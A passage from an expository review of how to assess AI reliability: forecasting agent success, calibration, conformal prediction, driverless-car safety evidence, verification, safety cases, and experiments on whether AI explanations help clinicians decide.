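θ is the agent's ability and β the task's difficulty. If they are equal, the agent has a 50% chance, and if ability is higher by 2, the chance is 88%. Ge and colleagues estimated the difficulty of new tasks from their descriptions and supporting files. On software repairs from a benchmark called SWE-bench Verified, the AUC was 0.84, against 0.72 for a forecaster that knew only each agent's average success rate. On two unseen benchmarks, the best versions reached 0.70 and 0.74, when knowing the true difficulty would have given 0.91. Part of the information came from the reference solution, which somebody who still needs the repair doesn't have. With the problem statement alone,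 the AUC on SWE-bench Verified was 0.79.

Even these figures may overstate the forecasters' skill. Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, collected results from 17 benchmarks and assigned every task the same difficulty. The AUC was still 0.715, because some agents are stronger than others. They therefore prefer measuring how well a forecaster ranks the tasks within a benchmark, on a scale where 0 is no better than random and 1 is perfect. Their best forecaster scored 0.40, but 0.23 on benchmarks it had not seen.

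A forecaster may also identify which tasks are hard without identifying which attempts will fail. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the same agent attempted two repairs ten times each, succeeding nine times on the first and once on the second. A forecaster that gives every attempt at the first repair a 10% chance of failure, and every attempt at the second a 90% chance, has an AUC of 0.90 over all 20 attempts. Its AUC within either task is 0.50, because it gives every attempt at that task the same probability.

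Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared successful and failed attempts at the same task. Monitors applied to the early part of an attempt had AUCs of only 0.50 to 0.55. Stopping unpromising attempts early would have required an AUC of roughly 0.84 to 0.93 to save resources. Predictions were more accurate later in the attempt and for weaker agents. If the same holds outside software, a hospital could use such forecasts to decide which kinds of question to give an LLM, but not to tell a doctor whether a particular answer is wrong.

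### Calibration

AUC measures only ranking. Someone who has to decide whether a 5% risk is acceptable also needs the 5% to be accurate. A forecaster is calibrated if events to which it assigns an 80% probability happen 80% of the time. To check this, researchers group forecasts with similar probabilities, compare each group's average forecast with how often the event occurred, and average the gaps. The demand-based forecaster of Zhou and colleagues had an average gap of about 1 percentage point on familiar tasks and 4 on new benchmarks.

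Calibration alone is not enough either. If an LLM answers 70% of questions correctly, a forecaster that assigns a 70% chance of success to every question is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't identify which questions the LLM is more likely to get right.

LLMs often misjudge how likely their own work is to succeed. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) found that some agents predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded on only 22% of tasks. Asking an agent to look for bugs in its work gave the best calibration. Surprisingly, estimates made before the task tended to separate successes from failures better than reviews made afterwards, though the difference was not always significant.

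How well a model's self-ratings predict its errors also depends on what it is asked to rate. Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, had 12 LLMs answer questions from 38 tasks and then rate themselves from 1 to 10 on confidence and six other scales. Ratings of effort or ability usually predicted errors better than confidence did. Effort worked better on reasoning tasks, and ability or confidence on recall questions. On the harder tasks, using the best scale for each model raised the AUC by an average of 6.7 points for commercial models and 8.9 for open ones. Users would probably gain less, because they would have to choose a scale in advance, whereas the researchers picked the best one after seeing the results.

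Researchers who have access to a model's internal numbers can estimate whether it will succeed without asking it. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) describes simple classifiers that use those numbers to estimate the model's chance of solving a mathematics or coding problem before it has written anything. The paper proposes using these classifiers to choose which model gets the problem.

### Prediction sets

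A hospital with a poorly calibrated model can still get a limited guarantee. The usual method, conformal prediction, gives a list of diagnoses instead of one, built so that the list contains the right diagnosis for 90% of patients.

Suppose the hospital has 99 past patients whose diagnoses doctors have confirmed and whose records played no part in training the model. For each one, the software computes a score equal to 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct diagnosis. A high score means that the model did badly. It sorts the scores and takes the one at position

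$$\lceil (n + 1)(1 - \alpha) \rceil = \lceil 100 \times 0.9 \rceil = 90$$

where *n* is the number of patients and α the accepted error rate. Say the 90th smallest score is 0.85. For a new patient, the software lists every diagnosis with a score of 0.85 or less, which means a probability of at least 0.15. If the model gives pneumonia 0.55, heart failure 0.25, a blood clot in the lung 0.12 and everything else less, the list is pneumonia and heart failure.

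If the new patient comes from the same population as the 99 calibration patients, the score of the new patient's true diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of falling in the first 90, in which case the list includes that diagnosis. This guarantee holds however bad the model is, although a bad model produces long lists. The 90% is an average over possible sets of calibration patients. With only 99 patients in the set, the true rate for a particular hospital could easily be 87% or 93%.

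A more serious weakness is that the 90% applies to all patients together. Suppose the list contains the right diagnosis for only 60% of a group that makes up a tenth of patients. The rate *x* among everyone else can make up the difference:

$$0.1 \times 0.60 + 0.9 \times x = 0.90 \quad\Rightarrow\quad x = \frac{0.84}{0.9} \approx 0.93$$

The hospital would meet its target while failing two in five of the smaller group. It can calculate a separate cut-off for that group, but it has to know which group to check and have enough confirmed cases. With nine patients, the 90% cut-off is the largest of their scores, and with fewer than nine, no finite cut-off gives the guarantee. Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues proved in 2021 that, without further assumptions, no method can promise 90% for every kind of patient and still give useful lists.

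The counting argument assumes that the patients are exchangeable, meaning that any order of the 100 was equally likely. Distribution shift breaks this assumption. If the hospital calibrates in summer and uses the lists during a winter flu epidemic, or replaces its scanner, the new patient is no longer a random member of the same 100. The lists will look the same, so staff will learn of the problem only by continuing to check them against confirmed diagnoses.

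### How many miles without a death

For a driverless car, the most direct evidence of safety is a long record without serious accidents. Suppose deaths occur independently at a constant rate of *r* per mile. The probability of driving *n* miles without one is then *e*⁻ʳⁿ. A developer who wants to show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than *r* needs enough miles that a car with that rate would have had at most a 5% chance of getting through them without a death:

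$$e^{-rn} \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{-\ln 0.05}{r} \approx \frac{3}{r}$$

In 2013 the American rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so *n*, the distance that must be driven without a death, is about 275 million miles. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock published this calculation in 2016 in *Driving to Safety*, and added that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. A single death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. Meeting the requirement would show only that the car is no worse than the average human driver, and that average includes drunk drivers.

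Injuries are much more common than deaths, at 77 per 100 million miles. The same formula gives 3.9 million miles for injuries, so a crash record like Waymo's can support claims about injuries long before it can support claims about deaths.

The derivation assumes that the car and its surroundings stay the same. Developers update their software constantly, and strictly speaking the count of miles should restart after any update that changes how the car drives. Miles driven in dry weather are also weak evidence of how the car will drive in snow. In practice, engineers assume that most of an old record still applies to a new version. This is reasonable for small changes, but the mileage does not test the assumption.

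The formula applies outside transport too. To show that a triage model misses no more than one stroke in 1,000, a hospital needs to test it on about 3,000 stroke patients and find no misses. Patients without strokes do not count towards the 3,000.

### Alternatives to mileage

#### Simulated scenarios

Most miles are uneventful, so developers simulate the eventful ones. If scenario *s* occurs *f_s* times per mile and the car crashes in a share *p_s* of simulated runs, the total crash rate is

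$$r = \sum_s f_s \, p_s$$

Suppose a child runs out between parked cars once every million miles, and a self-driving car hits the child in one of 10,000 simulations of this event. The scenario then adds one collision per 10 billion miles, a rate too low to measure on the road. In 2021, Waymo simulated its software in reconstructions of 72 fatal crashes from around Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver.

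Leaving a scenario off the list has the same effect on the sum as assuming it is perfectly safe. The result also depends on how realistically the simulator imitates cameras and other road users. Simulating cars one at a time would not have predicted the backlog of confirmation requests during the San Francisco blackout.

#### Deliberate search for failures

A search program can change a scenario step by step to make a crash more likely, for instance by having another car brake slightly later each time, rather than work through a list of scenarios. Engineers have used this approach to test aircraft collision avoidance systems as well as cars. It finds failures efficiently, but because it looks for extreme cases, it does not directly measure how common those failures are.

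In 2023, Shuo Feng and colleagues estimated crash rates for self-driving cars 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary simulation can. They trained simulated drivers to behave dangerously at critical moments, then weighted each crash by how likely such behaviour is in real traffic. The weights depend on the accuracy of the traffic data used to calculate them. If a search for failures finds none, the system may be safe, or the search may have missed the conditions in which it fails.

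#### Formal verification

Unlike tests, which cover only some inputs, a formal proof covers every input in a stated range. The best-known example concerns ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Engineers compressed its very large table of advice into 45 small neural networks. Each network takes five numbers, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both aircraft, and scores five pieces of advice, such as "strong left" or "clear of conflict".

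In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues checked statements about these networks, for example that a network never gives a certain kind of advice when the other aircraft is in a certain region. Each of the 300 units in a network either passes on a positive number or outputs zero. Once a program fixes which units output zero, the network is a linear function and the statement is easy to check. There are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, but Katz and colleagues' program rules out most without examining them separately. It proved some statements and found counterexamples to others.

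A proof like this doesn't cover the sensors that measure the distance, or whether following the advice for a whole minute keeps the aircraft apart. It is also only possible for statements that engineers can write as conditions on the inputs. "The other aircraft is 2,000 feet away" is easy to write this way, but nobody can define "there is a pedestrian in the picture" as a condition on pixels. Networks that recognise pedestrians are also far larger than these aircraft networks.

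#### Monitors that take over

Engineers can also leave the complicated system unverified and put a simple one beside it. The simple system watches for danger and takes control when necessary. For a car at speed *v* with a braking deceleration *a* and a reaction time *t*, a monitor could brake whenever the gap ahead falls below

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

At 20 metres per second, with half a second to react and a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, *d* is 50 metres. Engineers can verify this rule completely, and it applies whatever the main software does.

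If a car's cameras miss a pedestrian, a monitor without its own sensors may have no gap to measure. The monitor also needs a safe action to fall back on. Braking is usually safe for a car, but hardly so in a smoke-filled tunnel, and an aircraft cannot stop in flight. In medicine, the safe action is usually to ask a doctor. A hospital might do this whenever a prediction set contains more than one diagnosis, provided a doctor is available.

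#### The safety case

No single method covers everything, so developers combine them in a safety case, a written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated place. British regulators required safety cases from offshore oil operators after the Piper Alpha platform fire killed 167 people in 1988, and UL 4600, an American standard from 2020, applies the idea to driverless vehicles. The main claim might be that a shuttle is acceptably safe on a certain campus below 15 miles an hour. Narrower claims support it, for example that the shuttle detects pedestrians at night and can stop in time, and each of these claims has its own tests or proofs.

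Writing the argument down lets a reviewer see which claims have no evidence, but it does not produce new evidence. Small doubts also add up. If a case needs five independent claims and each is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all five are true is 77%. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for support and overlook contrary evidence. Having an independent reviewer try to show that the system is unsafe partly corrects for this.

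### New hospitals and later loans

Developers can usually measure the error rates of medical and credit models directly, because these models make many more decisions than cars have fatal accidents. The difficulty is choosing the right test cases. The easiest method is to set aside a random fifth of the data, but those cases come from the same hospital and years as the rest and share their peculiarities.

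In 2018 John Zech and colleagues trained a network to detect pneumonia on X-rays from two American institutions. Its AUC was 0.931 on a random set of new images from the same two institutions and 0.815 on images from a third. About 34% of the images from one of the original institutions showed pneumonia, compared with 1% at the other. A network could therefore do well on the first test partly by recognising where an image came from, which would not help it at a third hospital. Some hospital models have failed in use because nobody had tested them at other hospitals.

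A test at one new hospital is weak evidence about hospitals in general, because the sample size for that claim is the number of hospitals, not the number of patients. If a model works at five randomly chosen hospitals, the reasoning behind the mileage formula gives 95% confidence only that it fails at no more than 45% of hospitals, since 0.55⁵ is about 0.05. Hospitals that volunteer for a test are also rarely a random sample.

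Lenders can build a model on loans from earlier years and test it on later ones, as Schwartz and colleagues did with Lending Club loans. This shows whether the model stays accurate through ordinary changes in the economy. But if default means missing payments within two years, the newest usable loans are already two years old. A lender also never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so the test covers only applicants that an earlier model or loan officer approved. To fill this gap, the lender could approve a small random sample of the people it would normally refuse and accept the losses.

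### Whether validation can replace explanation

Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues argued in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021) that doctors should not rely on post-hoc explanations to judge individual decisions. When a heat map highlights part of a lung, doctors tend to assume that the network found what they would have looked for there. Ghassemi and colleagues instead recommend validating systems thoroughly on varied groups of patients. Doctors already accept this standard for drugs, and prescribed paracetamol for decades without fully understanding how it works. The researchers still see a use for explanations in debugging and auditing.

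Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel (2025), in *Beyond Explainability*, extend the argument to finance and criminal justice. They consider validation cheaper and easier to apply widely because it examines results rather than processes, and they want independent bodies to carry it out before and after a system goes into use. They propose combining validation with explainability, although their opening summary calls it an alternative. They write that validation "must not become a justification for perpetuating opacity", and would require developers to provide explanations wherever the cost is reasonable. They also think readable models are often confined to simple or low-stakes uses. This is hard to reconcile with the small differences in accuracy that researchers have found between readable and other models on clinical and credit data.

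The main reply is that a test covers only the conditions that someone thought to include. For example, no accuracy test on the hospitals' records would have exposed the asthma error in the pneumonia models. The comparison with drugs is also weaker than it looks, because a paracetamol tablet and the human liver are more or less the same in every hospital, while a diagnostic model's inputs change with the scanner and with local habits of record-keeping. Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel themselves call for research into how far anyone can validate a system that keeps changing. Validation also gives borrowers no reason for being refused a loan.

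Validation still seems to be better evidence than an explanation for deciding whether to use a system at all, since a convincing explanation of an untested model is worth very little. Explanations are more useful for deciding what to test. Janizek and colleagues probably wouldn't have thought to test how the skin cancer model responds to ink if they hadn't looked inside it.

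## Experiments on whether explanations improve medical decisions

Ghassemi and colleagues advised doctors not to judge individual decisions by post-hoc explanations. Researchers can test that advice by giving clinicians AI recommendations with and without explanations and counting the mistakes. In most of these experiments, good recommendations made clinicians more accurate and explanations added little. There is also little evidence that explanations help clinicians notice wrong recommendations.

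### Isolating the effect of an explanation

To measure what an explanation contributes, researchers need to test people without AI, with AI advice alone, and with the same advice plus an explanation. If they compare only the first and last conditions, they cannot tell whether the advice or the explanation made the difference.

Some of the advice must also be wrong. Suppose doctors have to say whether a mole is cancerous, and the AI system is right 80% of the time. Doctors who see only its answer follow it in 80% of cases, whether or not it is right. An explanation raises that to 90%, again whether or not the answer is right. Their accuracy without and with the explanation is then

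$$0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68 \qquad\qquad 0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74$$

Accuracy has risen by 6 percentage points, although the doctors are no better at telling good advice from bad and now follow bad advice more often. If the researchers had shown only correct advice, the gain would have been 10 points. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports an experiment in which all the advice was correct, so the improvement may mean only that explanations made people more likely to follow advice.

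Researchers can assign each condition to different people or take the same people through all of them. The second design needs fewer doctors, who are hard to recruit, but practice and tiredness can distort results in the later stages.

### Pooled results from many fields

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026; XAI means explainable AI) combined 33 studies of people choosing between fixed answers. AI advice with explanations improved performance by 0.52 standard deviations compared with no AI (95% interval 0.28 to 0.76), and by 0.09 compared with AI advice alone (0.01 to 0.16). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with explained advice would outperform about 70% of people without AI, but only 54% of people with unexplained advice, where 50% would mean no effect.

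Even the 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias by checking, for example, how the researchers assigned participants to groups and whether they reported results selectively. Explanations improved on plain advice by 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias, but by only 0.05 in those with a low risk, which was not statistically significant.

Five unusual results accounted for most of the variation between studies, and removing them left the average at 0.10. The small average therefore does not seem to be mainly the result of large gains in some studies offsetting large losses in others. Whether people saw feature attributions, counterfactuals or similar examples made no significant difference.

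Haag's analysis shows that explanations do little to improve decisions on average. It excluded experiments that tested the same people under several conditions, a design used by many of the studies of clinicians described below. It also excluded studies that asked people to predict the model's output, so whether explanations help people anticipate what a system will do remains an open question.

### Whether feedback makes explanations useful

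In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues analysed 74 studies of people working with AI. They compared each combination with whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, which is a more demanding standard than comparing it with the unaided person. Suppose a doctor is right 70% of the time, an AI system 90%, and the doctor using the system 85%. The system has helped the doctor, but patients would have been better off with the system alone. On average, the combinations did worse than the better of the two alone. They tended to do better only where people alone were more accurate than the AI, and explanations made no detectable difference.

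Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, suspected that the participants had no chance to learn when to trust the AI. In the typical study, people worked through about 30 cases in one session, with no practice and without being told the right answers. Only 10 of the 74 studies had any condition in which participants were told the right answers.

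Berger and colleagues reanalysed the results by whether people received explanations and feedback. When people got explanations but no feedback, the human-AI combination did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.31 standard deviations (interval −0.48 to −0.11). When they got both, it did better by 0.30 (interval −0.18 to 0.48), but the interval includes zero, so there may have been no benefit. Feedback made no clear difference in studies without explanations. They suggest that explanations become useful once people can check them against what turned out to be true. For instance, someone who learns that the AI is usually wrong when it cites a lesion's colour can discount that reason next time.

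This is plausible, but the evidence is correlational. None of the 74 studies randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not. Researchers who provide feedback may also choose tasks that are easier to learn, or an AI system whose mistakes are easier to spot. Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis 12 times, each time controlling for one other characteristic of the studies, and the direction of the effect stayed the same, but characteristics nobody recorded could still explain it. The estimate for explanations with feedback also comes from only 24 results, from at most ten studies.

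A more recent experiment by Daehwan Ahn and colleagues directly compared explanations with feedback. According to Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024), in *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, feedback had the stronger and more reliable effect on performance.

In medicine, feedback is often slow or missing. A dermatologist who removes a mole gets a laboratory result days later, but may never learn whether a mole left in place was cancerous. A hospital that wanted its staff to learn when an AI system fails would probably have to train them on old cases with known answers.

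### Small gains over plain advice

Several research teams have tested clinicians under each of the three conditions in turn. The table gives accuracy for the first two tasks and average error for the third.

| Task | Clinicians | No AI | Advice alone | Advice with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling melanoma from harmless moles | 116 | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Reading brain MRI scans | 35 | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |
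| Estimating the age of a fetus | 10 | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |

In each case the advice brought most of the improvement, and the further gain from the explanation was not statistically significant.

The melanoma study is a good test because its designers tried to answer the usual objections to heat maps. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2023) built a system that looks for signs dermatologists already use and diagnoses melanoma if it detects at least two. It then names the signs and outlines them on the picture, as a concept bottleneck model could. Clinicians trusted this system more than one that gave only a diagnosis, and felt more confident in their own answers, but were not significantly more accurate.

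Clinicians also agreed with the system more often with explanations (79.5% of the time) than without (77.1%). When the system was wrong, agreement rose from 63.0% without explanations to 67.9% with them. That second increase could easily be due to chance, but nothing suggests that the named signs helped clinicians catch mistakes.

A follow-up study of 76 dermatologists, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), reported a significant gain in accuracy over plain advice. So explanations of this kind may help a little, and the first study may have missed the effect by chance. The neurosurgeons in the brain-scan experiment, however, gained less than one percentage point from SmoothGrad heat maps. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, rated that experiment as one of only eight studies with a low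 risk of bias.

The third row of the table comes from *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, by Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues. Nine sonographers and a junior obstetrician estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images, 65 in each stage. Like the networks that Rudin prefers, the model explained each estimate by pointing to similar parts of its training images. The model alone had an average error of 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have done better by copying its estimates, whether or not they saw its explanations. They do not normally estimate age by eye, so a task closer to their training might have given a different result.

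In one experiment, some explanations made clinicians less accurate. Rezaeian and colleagues asked 28 clinicians, mostly radiologists, to classify breast scans as healthy, benign or malignant. With only the AI system's diagnosis, they were right about 74% of the time. Adding the probability of each diagnosis made almost no difference. When the system also marked the tumour's estimated location, accuracy dropped by about 7 percentage points, and it stayed about as low when the system showed which locations were more or less certain. Clinicians also took longer with that last version and found it harder to understand.

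The marked locations may have distracted the clinicians or made wrong diagnoses more convincing. But all the clinicians went through the conditions in the same order, from least to most information, with ten images in each. They may have been tired by the end, or the later images may have been harder. The researchers could have separated these possibilities from the effect of the explanations by varying the order.

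### Explanations that reveal a faulty model

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan ran the most direct test of whether explanations protect clinicians from a bad model, published in JAMA in 2023. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Each read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They were randomly assigned to see the AI predictions with or without heat maps as explanations. For half of the cases with predictions, the researchers used a model they had deliberately biased.

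The Hospitalist reported the results. Clinicians were right 73% of the time without AI.

| | Without heat maps | With heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heat maps recovered only about 2 of the 11 points that the biased model cost, a difference that could be due to chance.

This result is more troubling than the others because the explanations contained the information that clinicians needed. The researchers had made the problem obvious, with heat maps that highlighted parts of the X-ray unrelated to the illness, and expected clinicians to notice and disregard the predictions. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour says that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it communicates. A clinician who sees a coloured patch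 next to the lung has to know that the model relied on that patch, and conclude that the model's answer is probably worthless.

The experiment was an online survey with no real patients. Each person saw only three biased predictions and never learnt the right answers. Clinicians with more practice might do better, but rules that rely on people to catch errors by reading explanations usually assume they can do so without such practice.

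### Step-by-step explanations for radiologists

An LLM's step-by-step explanation ought to be easier for a doctor to check than a heat map. In 2026, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues tested such explanations on 101 American radiologists in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases from a medical journal's picture quiz, typing their answers instead of choosing from a list. One group worked alone. The others received advice from GPT-4 as a diagnosis alone, a list of five possible diagnoses with comments, or a step-by-step explanation.

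Radiologists given the step-by-step explanations were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those given only a diagnosis (interval 0.3 to 14.2). Radiologists given the other two formats were not significantly more accurate than those without AI.

However, the step-by-step group also got better advice, because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step changes its answers as well as its explanations. It got 16 of the 20 cases right (80%) when it reasoned step by step and 15 (75%) when it gave only a diagnosis. One more correct piece of advice can raise a radiologist's score by at most 5 points, so it could account for much of the 7.2-point advantage but not all of it.

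Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove this difference in two ways. When they adjusted statistically for whether the advice was right, the step-by-step group still did better. When they kept only the cases where the advice was right in every format or wrong in every format, the radiologists scored 94.0% with step-by-step explanations and 89.6% with a diagnosis alone, and the difference was not significant. They argue that the second check discards the cases in which support matters most, which is true, but the groups also received different advice in those cases.

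They attribute the benefit to radiologists spotting errors in the written reasoning, but their figures only partly support this. Radiologists given step-by-step explanations followed GPT-4's wrong advice about 30% of the time, compared with 25% to 31% for those given a bare diagnosis, depending on whether the short accompanying text was accurate. The explanations therefore do not seem to have made wrong advice easier to reject. They may have made right advice easier to accept, since radiologists followed it at least 91% of the time with step-by-step explanations and 81% to 90% of the time with a bare diagnosis.

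The lists did much worse. When the diagnosis at the top of the list was wrong, radiologists chose it 63% to 80% of the time. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so doctors stop thinking of others. If so, hospitals that use prediction sets should worry about patients whose diagnosis is missing from the set. The wrong answers came from different cases in each group, though, so part of the gap may reflect how tempting those mistakes were.

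### Explanations for doctors and lay people

Researchers from MIT, Columbia University and elsewhere, including Ghassemi, compared doctors with the general public. Their results appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. An earlier version of the paper, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), describes the experiments in detail.

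In one experiment, 623 lay people judged whether photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole. Each saw 12 photographs, and the AI system was right about 10 of them. Everyone saw its prediction and its confidence. Depending on the group, they also saw a heat map, similar images or an explanation written by an LLM. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with working alone.

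| Explanation | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| LLM explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The LLM explanations made people follow the AI more, whether or not it was right. The overall benefit therefore depended on how often the AI was right in the experiment, since (10 × 13.4 − 2 × 21.1) ÷ 12 is about 7.7. People trusted the LLM's explanations even when dermatologists had rated them as poor. In one case, the AI mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, and the LLM supported the mistake by pointing out that the mole's two halves did not match.

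If people behaved the same way with a less accurate system, the LLM explanations would remain better than the prediction alone until the system's accuracy fell to about 58%. By then, people would do better without the system. The explanations were therefore worth having if we consider only average accuracy. But average accuracy counts missing a melanoma the same as mistaking a harmless mole for one. Most of the improvement from using the AI came from recognising harmless moles, which saves people a worrying visit to the doctor. A persuasive explanation that a melanoma is harmless could lead to someone's death.

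The other experiment gave 153 primary care doctors a much harder task. They had up to three guesses to name the skin disease in a photograph. Without AI, their first guess was right only 11.5% of the time. The prediction alone raised this by 25.8 percentage points and the LLM explanation by 17.7. The difference of 8.1 points was not significant, with an interval from 20.7 points worse with the LLM explanation to 4.4 points better. Zewe's statement in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians "performed best when given only a model's prediction" is therefore true only of the averages.

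Wrong advice hardly affected the doctors' accuracy, and the researchers conclude that doctors are better than lay people at resisting it. This is difficult to judge because the two groups did different tasks. A lay person who rejected wrong advice about a mole automatically gave the right answer, because there were only two options, whereas a doctor who rejected wrong advice still had to name the disease. The doctors were also right only 11.5% of the time on their own, so bad advice could not lower their accuracy by more than 11.5 percentage points.

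The researchers also tested 320 medical students on the same task, and classed participants as "deferential" if they got every case wrong that the AI got wrong. A larger share of students than doctors were deferential. But each person saw only two or three such cases. At the doctors' average accuracy, someone who saw two and ignored the AI would still get both wrong, and count as deferential, 78% of the time (0.885²). Some of the students may have been following the AI, and others may not have known the answer.

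### Why radiologists gained and primary care doctors did not

Radiologists seemed to benefit from an LLM's explanations, while primary care doctors in the dermatology study seemed to do better without them. Part of this difference comes from how the experiments were designed. In the dermatology study, a separate model made the prediction and the LLM only explained it, so every group received advice of the same quality. In the radiology study, the step-by-step explanations came with more accurate advice. The doctors who saw only a prediction in the dermatology study also saw how confident the model was, which may have been a better guide to when to trust it than a written explanation.

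The participants differed too. The radiologists were interpreting the kind of scan they read every day, and had a short patient history that they could compare with the LLM's reasoning. The primary care doctors had a single photograph, no history and little chance of recognising the disease, which would have made the LLM's argument hard to check.

Chance is also a plausible explanation for the difference between the two studies. The radiologists' gain over a bare diagnosis could be anything from 0.3 to 14.2 points, and the primary care doctors' result could be anything from a loss of 20.7 points to a gain of 4.4. A true benefit of 2 or 3 points in both settings would fit both studies and would not be far from what Haag found across all fields.

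### What expertise changes

Xu, the dermatology study's lead author, told Zewe that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, whereas a non-expert uses the explanation to form an opinion. This makes sense, and it would explain why fluent text is riskier for patients who consult a chatbot at home. But the biased model in the JAMA experiment misled clinicians despite their medical training, and wrong advice about melanoma also misled clinicians in about two-thirds of cases. Being able to make the particular diagnosis without help may matter more than general medical expertise.

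Studies that compare clinicians with each other disagree on whether expertise affects how much explanations help. Nicolson and colleagues cite an experiment by Susanne Gaube and colleagues in which explanations helped people who did not specialise in reading X-rays, but did not help specialists. In the first melanoma study, clinicians with more experience of examining moles through a magnifier gained slightly more from the explanations, but experience made no difference in the follow-up.

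The timing of the advice may matter as much as who the doctor is. Xu and colleagues had half of their participants commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, and showed the other half the AI's diagnosis first. Among doctors with LLM explanations, seeing the AI's diagnosis first increased the share who were deferential by 19 percentage points. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend that clinicians make their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's. This may have a drawback, because Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which early suggestions improved diagnosis and late ones hardly helped. In Xu and colleagues' dermatology study, the order made no difference to final accuracy in either group.

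### Trust, acceptance and accuracy

Some researchers measure whether clinicians accept a system's advice, which is easier than establishing whether the advice was right. In *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025), 63 surgeons and physicians made decisions about ordering blood before an operation, first without the system and then with its recommendation. They saw either the recommendation alone, the recommendation with SHAP values, or both with an explanation in clinical terms. They accepted the advice most readily with the clinical explanation. This finding is useful for a system that hospitals have already validated, but greater acceptance may do harm if the system makes mistakes.

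Nicolson and colleagues measured acceptance as the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{AI estimate} - \text{first estimate}}$$

If a sonographer first estimates 200 days, the model estimates 220, and the sonographer settles on 213, the weight is 0.65. The average weight was 0.65 when sonographers saw only the model's estimate and 0.71 when they also saw explanations, which was not a significant change.

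The researchers also measured how often clinicians used the model when its estimate was better than theirs and ignored it when it was worse. Clinicians did this for 65.8% of images when they saw no explanations and 69.2% when they saw them, which was again not a significant difference. With explanations, they ignored a better estimate more often than they followed a worse one, so a design that only made them more sceptical of the model might have made their estimates worse.

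Explanations do not reliably increase trust either. Trust rose in the melanoma study but did not change significantly among the sonographers, who were less willing to use such a system in their own practice after the experiment than before. In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, adding explanations did not significantly change how far health workers trusted a model, how satisfied they were with it or how well they felt they understood it.

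Asking doctors which explanations are useful gives mixed results as well. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* reports an experiment on prescribing for sepsis, in which doctors' ratings of the explanations did not correlate with how closely they followed the advice. The sonographers who found the explanations helpful tended to improve when they saw them, but they gave these ratings at the end, when they may already have sensed how well they were doing.

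The averages hide large differences between individuals. One of the ten clinicians in the ultrasound study agreed with the model on 49% of images before seeing explanations and on 98% afterwards. Another's agreement fell from 97% to 69%. Some clinicians became more accurate with explanations and some less. Nicolson and colleagues found nothing they could have known beforehand, such as age, experience or attitude to AI, that predicted who would benefit. With ten participants, though, they could have detected only a very strong relationship.

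## Experiments on human oversight in finance, security and driving

Fraud analysts, baggage screeners and drivers need to know when to overrule an AI system, just as clinicians do. Explanations would help them most by making the system's behaviour easier to anticipate. Haag's pooled analysis left out experiments in which people had to predict a model's output, but researchers have run a number of them.

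### Guessing what a model will do

Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed a forward-prediction task, in which people guess a model's output. In the counterfactual version of this task, people see the model's output for one case and guess what it would output if the case were slightly different.

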